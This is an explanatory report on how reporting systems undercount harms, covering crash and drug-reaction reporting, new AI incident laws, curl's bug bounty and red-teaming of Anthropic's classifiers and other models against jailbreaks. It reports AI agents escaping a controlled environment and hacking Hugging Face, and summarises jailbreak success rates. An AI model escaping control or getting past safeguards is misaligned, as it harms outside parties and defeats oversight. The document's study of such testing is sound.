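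The association's best argument is about the time compliance takes. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year and allows two hours for each, but companies must also check crashes that turn out not to be reportable. From 2018 to 2022, carmakers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under a separate program. If each took an hour to check, that would add 18,000 hours, nearly doubling NHTSA's estimate of 19,208 hours for the whole order. But many of those claims involved cars without Level 2, so the actual increase could be much smaller.

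In May 2026, NHTSA rejected most of the proposals from both sides. It kept its definition of notice and the Level 2 reports, which it said had informed numerous investigations. It also declined to collect mileage, because it sees the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. This is reasonable for investigators, who need one good lead more than an accurate rate. NHTSA can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation, but the public still can't tell which system is safer. The agency plans to turn the order, which would otherwise expire in 2028, into a permanent regulation.

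### How much a duty changed in medicine

Nobody has measured what share of Level 2 crashes goes unreported, but researchers have measured under-reporting of drug side effects. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reports authorities or manufacturers received with a fuller count of side effects, obtained for example by searching patients' records. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

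The share of cases that go unreported varies too widely for anyone to estimate the total by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor. If 94% of cases go unreported, 100 reports represent about 1,700 cases. At 82% they represent about 560, and at 98% they represent 5,000.

In the US, drug manufacturers must tell the regulator about any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors generally have no such duty. Such complaints should therefore reach the government if they reach a company, but a company can't pass on what doctors don't report. Similarly, carmakers without telemetry can report only the crashes that someone tells them about.

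Some countries, including Sweden, have put the duty to report on doctors, who are much closer to the event. Bäckström, Mjörndal and Dahlqvist (2004) looked for serious side effects in Swedish hospital records and found that doctors had failed to report 86% of them. In Hazell and Shakir's review, the median share unreported was 85% for specific serious side effects. The studies covered different drugs and illnesses, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the Swedish duty had a large effect.

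A doctor may not report a drug reaction because they don't suspect the drug, think the reaction is too well known to mention, or are too busy, and the authorities rarely find out. Making doctors more aware of the reporting system can increase reporting more than an unenforced law does. In a randomised trial in Portugal, Figueiras and colleagues (2006) found that educational visits increased doctors' reports about tenfold, although the effect faded within about a year.

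Carmakers have stronger reasons to comply with reporting rules than those doctors did. They face large fines, and a crash leaves a wreck, a police file and often an insurance claim. For AI companies, the outside evidence depends on the type of harm. The victim of a hacked server has evidence of the attack, but a chatbot's bad advice may be recorded only in the company's own logs.

### The new laws on AI incidents

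The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and the most widespread harms | National authorities |
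| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

The EU defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

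Article 73 covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The original start date was August 2026, but that year EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for most such uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will have little practical effect until those rules apply.

Article 73 could eventually produce reports of some harms that incident databases miss. Illegal discrimination by a credit model would count as a serious incident even if nobody was injured. The AI Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to tell its provider about any serious incident they identify, so the provider doesn't have to depend on its own monitoring. But a lender using the model would still have to notice the pattern, and reporting it would mean admitting that the lender may have broken the law. The duty mainly affects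 disclosure, which is one of the six stages between a harm and a public record. The authorities must also protect confidential information, and the AI Act does not require them to publish each report.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes its reporting rules as a way to track severe or high-risk events, and the law defines those events narrowly:

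- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if someone dies or is injured
- loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is injured
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

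Members of the public can also file reports, but otherwise the state depends on the developer to notice such an event and decide that it qualifies. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027. By contrast, anyone can download NHTSA's crash reports, which name the company.

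The state might also receive fewer reports in future. The California Legislature allowed the office to recognise federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, even if those rules don't require companies to report to California.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. It defines incidents much as California does, but gives companies 72 hours to report them instead of California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline gets information to officials sooner but doesn't increase the number of incidents that companies notice. New York's new office will also publish annual reports.

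### A serious incident below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a controlled environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. California decided that this did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definitions help explain why, since a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

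The public learned about the attack anyway. But if the law doesn't cover incidents like this, the January summary could report no critical incidents for a year in which agents had broken out and attacked another company. That zero would not be evidence of safety. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It recommended wider incident reporting, among other measures, but these proposals are not yet law.

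OpenAI also asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company that intends to disclose its incidents anyway can benefit from a wider duty to report, because its competitors would have to disclose theirs too.

California's attorney general then opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. This came a day after reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would probably escalate its own investigation of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

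A subpoena lets an investigator ask about matters the company would have left out and obtain internal records that no reporting law covers. But investigators have to know where to look. California's subpoena came after a known attack, so companies with undetected or undisclosed incidents were less likely to receive one. The evidence also usually stays confidential unless a case goes to court.

In November, California sued OpenAI, blaming the attack on a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Other companies may conclude from the lawsuit that it is safer to disclose only what the law requires.

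### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has dealt with this fear of punishment for half a century. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided a crash. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

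The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can now report mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

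The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many about events nobody else would have known of. NASA warns that these reports can't show how common a problem is. The waiver adds another selection effect, since pilots have the most to gain from reporting mistakes they expect the FAA to discover.

Aviation uses confidential reporting alongside legal duties to report. Airlines must notify the government immediately of an accident, and flight recorders give investigators evidence that does not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. Legal duties work best for events that are easy to define and hard to hide, such as crashes. Confidential reporting is better suited to near misses, which only the people involved may know about and which a legal definition based on deaths and injuries would exclude.

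AI companies have many such near misses, including escapes from test environments that do no lasting damage. A confidential scheme could collect reports of them from individual engineers as well as from companies, and officials could learn of a weakness before anyone was hurt. But the people who reported would be harder to protect than pilots are. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake on the same approach, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, and an engineer's colleagues could probably recognise an unusual incident even with every name removed.

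## curl's bug bounty and what paid reporting reveals

Pilots who report their own mistakes usually avoid a penalty, while people who report software flaws often earn money through a bug bounty. The size of the bounty and the rules for earning it influence which flaws get reported.

The open-source project curl has kept an unusually full public record of such reports. Its software transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost 30 years ago and still leads it, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion in *The pressure*.

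### From worthless reports to good ones

The curl project launched its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a website that handles reports of security flaws. It later typically paid about $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one (Stenberg 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). By October 2024 the team had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 as security vulnerabilities and 92 as ordinary bugs. Nearly all the rest described no real problem, but the team could usually dismiss those within minutes.

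AI made bad reports much more work to dismiss, because a language model can describe a non-existent flaw at length and in convincing detail. In July 2025, Stenberg described about 20% of the year's submissions so far as "AI slop" (*Death by a thousand slops*, 2025). Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. The project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. By then the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000.

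In March, good reports began to arrive in large numbers, almost all written with AI. The table draws on several of Stenberg's posts, including the *Daniel's week* newsletter of 2 January 2026, which gives the totals for 2024 and 2025, and *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), which describes the change that spring.

| Period | Reward | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to spring 2022 | Yes | 129 (5 a month) | 13% |
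| 2024 | Yes | 86 (7 a month) | about 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | 181 (15 a month) | under 5% |
| March–April 2026 | No | about 30 a month | 15–16% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives about one valid report a month in 2024, slightly fewer in 2025 and almost five in spring 2026. Judging by the number of reports, curl's security got much worse in 2025, but the number of real flaws reported hardly changed. The share of reports confirmed is also a poor guide, since it was about the same in 2024 and spring 2026, even though real flaws were reported four or five times as often in spring 2026.

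Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. That is nearly as many in under 11 months as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. The code probably did not become so much worse so quickly, and one flaw that the team confirmed in February was more than 20 years old.

### Money or better tools

The curl project ended its reward only weeks before the reports improved, so the dates alone don't show how much of the improvement came from ending the reward and how much from better AI tools.

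Money can't explain the increase in good reports, because the project had already stopped paying. When someone asked what had changed in March, Stenberg replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll on social media, maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. Maintainers who hadn't seen it had less reason to reply, but so many examples make it unlikely that the cause was specific to curl.

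Why the worthless reports stopped is less clear. Stenberg had ended the payments to discourage them, and fewer reports did arrive in February. But the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and in the *Daniel's week* newsletter of 12 February 2026 Stenberg couldn't yet tell whether the drop would last. The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without a reward, and few worthless reports came in. The reason may instead be that better AI models invented fewer flaws. A comparison with similar projects that kept paying would help settle this.

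HackerOne told the curl project that while curl's reports rose sharply in 2025, reports to other open-source programs with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. People could use the same AI tools and hope for a reward there too, which makes it harder to attribute curl's increase to AI tools and bounties alone. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the cause but says nobody knows why curl suffered more. Its fame may have contributed, since finding a flaw in curl can improve a security researcher's reputation.

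### A few people find most of the flaws

By October 2024, the project had paid 69 rewards, 25 of them to one person, Harry Sintonen. If Sintonen had studied other software instead, the record might have contained a third fewer flaws, though other people would probably have found some of the flaws he reported eventually.

Later, about a year of work by engineers at Aisle, a company that searches code with AI, led to 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person had found. A project might look safer than curl only because Aisle had not examined it.

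A single search can also mislead. In May 2026 someone ran Anthropic's model Mythos on curl's code, and Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported that only one of the five vulnerabilities the model flagged was real. The following month, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues, of which the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability (*Daniel's week*, 12 June 2026). Yet by then the team had 18 vulnerabilities from all sources awaiting publication.

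Yields were this low partly because earlier searchers had already removed the easier flaws. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in the months before the Mythos scan. The number of flaws a tool finds therefore depends on when someone runs it, so a tool run last can look worse than an equally good one run first.

The number of reports accepted as vulnerabilities also depends on the team's standards. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The team accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. It had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, partly because AI tools kept finding problems that no user was likely to encounter. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

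### What a higher reward attracts

In 2024, before AI tools for finding flaws had spread widely, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 but left the reward for the lowest tier unchanged. Because of that timing, the effect of money is easier to isolate at Google than at curl. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July 2024. The data covered 957 bugs from 487 people. For comparison, the paper used two other Google programs whose rewards had not changed.

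The total rose by about 13 bugs a month, or 37%. But when the researchers fitted separate trends before and after July, they found no clear jump at the change, so they could not firmly attribute the rise to the money.

The evidence is stronger for the most valuable bugs. Reports about the most sensitive products rose by three a month, with a clear jump in July. Google's reviewers marked the reports for 4.7 bugs a month as exceptionally good, up from 1.5. The comparison programs showed no significant change for any type of bug.

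The researchers also calculated elasticities, which divide the percentage change in the number of bugs by the percentage change in the average reward paid. For the exceptionally good reports, a 157% higher reward came with 211% more bugs, an elasticity of 1.3. For bugs of high or critical severity in any product, the elasticity was only 0.24. For the most sensitive products it was 7.2, but this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.

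After the reward rose, about as many newcomers joined each month as before, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and earlier participants shifted their focus to the most valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants find flaws by chance or as a hobby and hardly respond to money once the reward is enough to justify writing a report, while professionals, who earn much of their income this way, go where the pay is best.

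All six authors were affiliated with Google and used its private data. They warn that something else could have changed in July 2024. If their explanation is right, a reader who looked only at the counts would have concluded that Google's most sensitive products had suddenly become less secure, when people had only started looking harder. One of the middle tiers could give the opposite impression, since its share of reports fell after the change, possibly because researchers had moved to better-paid work.

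### Flaws that a program does not accept

A bounty's scope lists the products and types of flaw that qualify. curl's scope covered the software but not the project's website or mail server, which saved the team from paying for trivial findings. On HackerOne, reporters also lose reputation when a team closes a report as not applicable, so careful reporters have a reason not to report anything that might fall outside the scope.

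AI companies' disclosure policies exclude some of the best-known AI failures. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18%, or 48 companies, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The percentages below are therefore based on a small number of policies.

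| Type of flaw | In scope |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as protecting data | 91% |
| Model extraction: copying a model by questioning it | 90% |
| Adversarial examples: inputs altered to fool a model | 80% |
| Prompt injection: instructions slipped into a model's input | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking: getting a model to break its own rules | 27% |
| Hallucination: invented facts | 17% |

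This pattern makes sense because a bounty works best when a reporter can demonstrate a specific fault and an engineer can fix it. A company that paid for every invented fact would pay indefinitely and learn little from each report. Some companies handle jailbreaks separately, as Anthropic has done in a program for invited testers.

The exclusions still distort the record. Suppose outsiders find 100 prompt injections and 400 jailbreaks in a chatbot in one year, and its maker's bounty accepts only prompt injections. If they report 60 of the prompt injections, the company can truthfully announce that its bounty confirmed 60 flaws and no jailbreaks. The people who found the jailbreaks may post them online, sell them or forget about them, but the company's statistics will not include them.

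Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies from the AI Incident Database. Most incidents concerned harmful or false content, while the policies focused on technical flaws. Neither source shows which problem is more common, since journalists favour shocking replies and companies favour faults they can fix. But bounty statistics alone would leave out most of the kinds of failure that reach the news.

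### What a low number of valid reports can mean

In 2024 Stenberg considered it "pretty hard to find a security problem in curl these days", and the team was confirming perhaps a dozen a year. In 2026 it confirmed 81. This suggests that people had earlier found most of what they could with the methods and effort of the time, although an outsider in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that few problems were left.

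If a bug bounty receives three valid reports in a year, the software might have had 10 flaws, of which hunters found 30%, or 300, of which they found 1%. The share they find falls when few skilled people are looking or when the reward doesn't justify the work. A narrow scope also lowers the count, because hunters may find flaws that they cannot report. A company that wants outsiders to read a low count as good news should publish how many people searched and for how long, what it paid, and which reports it rejected as out of scope.

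Reports may also be missing because a project isn't accepting them. In July 2026 curl's exhausted maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month, and almost none arrived. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, feared that a backlog would follow. According to the *Daniel's week* newsletters of August 2026, the team received only seven reports in the first week after reopening on 3 August, and one was valid. But by early October it had 22 vulnerabilities ready to announce, including only the third of high severity since 2021, so the lack of reports in July and August was not a sign that curl had run out of flaws.

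### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between two lists gives an unreliable total for AI incidents, because the databases draw on the same news. It works better for software flaws if two groups search the same version of the code without contact. Suppose the first group finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second group has then found 30% of the first group's flaws, and if it found the same share of all the flaws, the total is 100:

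**estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100**

Together the groups have found 40 + 30 − 12, or 58 different flaws, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain. When the overlap is small, chance can change the estimate a lot. With 8 flaws in common the estimated total would be 150, and with 16 it would be 75.

A more serious problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the code really has 200 flaws, 20 easy and 180 hard:

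| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the code | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| First group finds | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Second group finds | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Both find, on average | 9.6 | 2.4 | 12 |

The groups report the same numbers as before, and the formula again gives 100, but the true total is 200 and 142 flaws remain unfound. Most of the overlap comes from the easy flaws, which both groups were likely to find, so the second group found 30% of the first group's flaws but only 15% of all flaws.

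The cause is a covariance, as it was for survey volunteers. On average, the first group has a 20% chance of finding a flaw and the second has a 15% chance. If the two chances were unrelated, the groups would have 3% of the flaws in common. They actually have 6% in common, because flaws that are easy for one group to find are also easy for the other. This makes the estimate half the true total.

Shared tools make this worse. Two groups that use the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, and almost everyone who now reports flaws in curl uses AI. Stenberg has noticed very detailed duplicate reports that people could not have written independently. Such reports could overlap heavily even when many flaws remain, which would make an analyst's estimate of the total too low. Groups that specialise in different parts of the code cause the opposite error, because their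 reports overlap too little.

The method needs duplicate reports, as does the one used to estimate how quickly New Yorkers report damaged trees. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates from their data, which was right for counting distinct bugs but left no overlap to measure. To estimate how many bugs remain, a program should keep every duplicate and record who sent it, when, and which version of the code and which tool they used.

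Even then, many duplicates may never arrive. A bounty that pays only the first person to report a flaw gives the second little reason to report it, and nobody can rediscover a flaw in code that the team has already fixed. Both effects make the overlap too small and the estimated total too high. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so anyone who finds the same flaw later can see that it is already known and may not report it.

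## Recruiting red teams and searching on purpose for failures

Anyone may send curl a vulnerability report, so the people who search its code are self-selected. A company that sets up a red team decides whom to admit, what to tell them and how long to give them, and each decision can change which failures they find. Anthropic published an unusually full account of these choices in January 2025, when it tested a defence for Claude.

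### Who tested Anthropic's filters

The defence, called Constitutional Classifiers, uses one filter to check what the user writes and another to check Claude's reply. The filters block content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in such a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, with help from HackerOne, recruited people to look for one.

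| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | 800 |
| People invited | 405 |
| People who became active | 183 |
| Reports submitted | 113 |
| Reports analysed | 85 |

All but six of the people invited came through a public page on Anthropic's website. Applicants answered open-ended questions, and a language model scored their answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited the highest scorers. It counted people as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. The researchers left out 17 of the 113 reports as not applicable, nine because they attacked the wrong subject and two because later versions had replaced them.

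Participants had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and none contained more than five answers with full detail.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that this took about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody had timed the participants, so the researchers divided the usage logs into windows of equal length and counted every window in which a person sent a query. They chose the window length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The researchers acknowledge that these participants may have overstated their hours. The survey participants may also have worked differently from those who didn't answer. If they spent longer thinking between queries, the method overestimated everyone else's hours.

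The ethics score was a sensible precaution, because Anthropic was paying strangers to extract dangerous information, but it was likely to remove the applicants who most resembled malicious attackers. The skill score, by contrast, made the team more capable than the applicants as a whole. Neither score could affect people who never applied, such as criminals who wouldn't give a company their names or people who wanted to keep a working method for themselves.

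A single success would have proved that the filters could be broken, but the volunteers' failure is much weaker evidence about attackers who would never apply. The test could have made the filters look weaker than they would be against a determined criminal, because Anthropic explained how the system worked and told participants which of their answers had passed. It could also have made the filters look stronger, because participants had less reason to persist than a real attacker. Anthropic paid for answers with only half the detail, and Sharma and colleagues note that people might find stronger attacks with enough incentive.

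### What later tests found

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a newer version for a week. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody had got through all eight questions.

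The public spent about 3,700 hours on this test, roughly as much as the invited group had spent on the first. The newer filters blocked far fewer ordinary requests and the questions covered only chemical weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that open recruitment works better. Still, the result shows how easily a smaller group could miss a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counts 339 participants, which seems to include only those who passed the first question. If each person had a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 would find none 58% of the time.

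Anthropic has since tested further versions through a bounty program. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them by the number of serious flaws found per thousand queries. A flaw counted as serious if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Dividing by queries adjusts for how much testers searched, much as dividing crashes by miles adjusts for how much people drove.

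| Version | Queries | Serious flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Second | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Third | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Fourth | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first version to the fourth, but the fourth version's rate is based on a single flaw. If the fourth version had been no better than the first, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions and raised the top reward. The practice and the higher reward probably made participants more effective, in which case the table understates the improvement.

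The query counts also leave out anyone whose requests the filters refused less than 5% of the time, because Anthropic wanted to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. The rule could exclude an attacker skilled enough that the filters rarely refused their requests, although such a person would presumably have claimed the reward.

Tests of the third version give the clearest evidence that recruitment matters. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries without finding any universal jailbreaks, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. Both groups attacked the same system, so the difference came from the searchers, their tools or how hard they tried.

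### Instructions and the people who follow them

Instructions also affect what a red team finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. They then had a language model rewrite five real sets of instructions for human red teams, adapting each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, for a total of 45 versions. An AI attacker followed each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five models, and another AI model judged the replies. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

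| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, almost as much as a typical change in the model under attack, which multiplied them by 1.31. Someone comparing two companies' red-team reports could therefore mistake a difference in instructions for a difference in safety. The most effective level of detail in the instructions also depended on the harm. Going from narrow to very specific instructions raised the success rate from 16.0% to 22.7% for psychological harm but lowered it from 18.9% to 15.3% for harm to people's autonomy.

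The results for examples and definitions are less certain than they may seem from the number of attacks. The comparison between texts with and without examples rests on only five original texts, and something else about them could explain the difference. The study also had no human participants. People can ask what an instruction means, or ignore it, so the effect on a human team could be larger or smaller. Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they used a stronger AI model as the attacker. They argue that anyone who publishes a success rate should also disclose the instructions, or at least describe them.

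Personal experience may help people find failures that others would overlook. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as less able than graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express this prejudice. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many drew on discrimination they had experienced or feared. One former private tutor, for example, had heard that parents wanted tutors only from prestigious universities.

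The work also sharply increased participants' distress and negative feelings, by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. They became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Participants also described a sense of purpose in protecting others, and 14 wanted more time.

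The researchers chose the 20 participants from 117 volunteers, after excluding seven who showed signs of trauma. Excluding them was right, but it means the study probably understates how much such work would distress the targeted group as a whole. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that outsiders would have found fewer failures or suffered less.

The reported failure rate also depends on who judges the replies. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of the group targeted by a stereotype rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did, but they don't report the size of the difference. If, for example, outsiders would call 10 of 100 conversations harmful and members of the group would call 20 harmful, a company could halve its reported failure rate by using outsiders as judges instead of members. Members' ratings are probably the better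 guide if the claim is about harm to their group, but publishing both figures would let readers see how much the choice of judges affects the result.

Interviews with practitioners suggest that testing rarely covers some harms. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate collections of test prompts, and concluded that their ideas of risk tend to overlook particular users and the context in which people use a model. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China and found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often stayed invisible until after release. Only two of the 17 were women, and some joined through acquaintances, so the study can't show how common the problem is. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, note that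 most testing is still in English, so it can miss failures that occur only in other languages.

### Searching on purpose

Adversarial sampling means deliberately looking for inputs on which a system fails. It doesn't depend on harmed users coming forward, so it avoids one of the main weaknesses of voluntary reports. It can prove that a failure exists and give some idea of how much skill, time or money it takes to find. But the results can't show how often ordinary users encounter the failure, which is also true of OpenAI's difficult test conversations about suicide.

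*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared two ways of searching for attacks made from 67 known building blocks. A computer combined the blocks at random to make 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers tried the attacks in July on the main models of four companies. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five dangerous fields.

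| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-built attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold. With half as many attacks, the expert found about 6 times as many jailbreaks in Grok and 13 times as many in Gemini, or about 12 and 26 times as many per attack.

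Grok failed 77% of the time against the expert and 6% of the time against the random attacks, so a reader who saw only one set of results might badly misjudge how the model did on the other. Neither figure describes ordinary use, since even the "random" attacks were all attempts to obtain dangerous information. The figures are more useful for comparing models or estimating an attacker's costs. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker who already had its tools would spend an average of $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok by random search, and $278 for Gemini.

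The two methods found Grok and Gemini weak in mostly the same areas. Across the ten combinations of model and field, the methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search succeeded much less often, but engineers using it would have focused on largely the same problems.

### What no failures in 3,000 uses can show

Random sampling suits the question of how often users meet a failure. Suppose a developer checks 3,000 randomly chosen uses of a chatbot and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The developer can find the highest plausible rate by asking which value of p would make the result only 5% likely:

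**(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000**

If n random uses produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A rate below 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. If people used the chatbot 100 million times a day, it could fail up to 100,000 of those times. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would have to check 3 million uses and find no failures. The calculation also assumes that the checkers recognise every failure. FAR.AI's automated graders missed about 24% of the successful attacks that its human reviewers identified. If the developer's checkers missed a quarter of failures, the limit would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 750.

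We can learn very little about a determined attacker from the sample. If one use in a million came from such a person, there would be a 99.7% chance that the 3,000 sampled uses included none of their attempts. An attacker can also try thousands of inputs until one works and then keep using it, so a chatbot that passed the random check could still fail every time that person used it.

When FAR.AI finds no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks, the rule of three implies that probably fewer than 0.3% of the possible combinations of attack building blocks work. But there are more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still work. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which require more resources but can be more effective against strong defences.

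### Combining directed and random searches

Anthropic needed a random sample as well as a red team to judge its filters. The red team's members were asking forbidden questions, so they could not measure how often the filters refused ordinary requests. Without that measurement their result meant little, because a filter that blocked everything would withstand any red team. The prototype that withstood the invited participants would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. For the newer version, Sharma and colleagues checked 5,000 randomly chosen conversations and found that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant.

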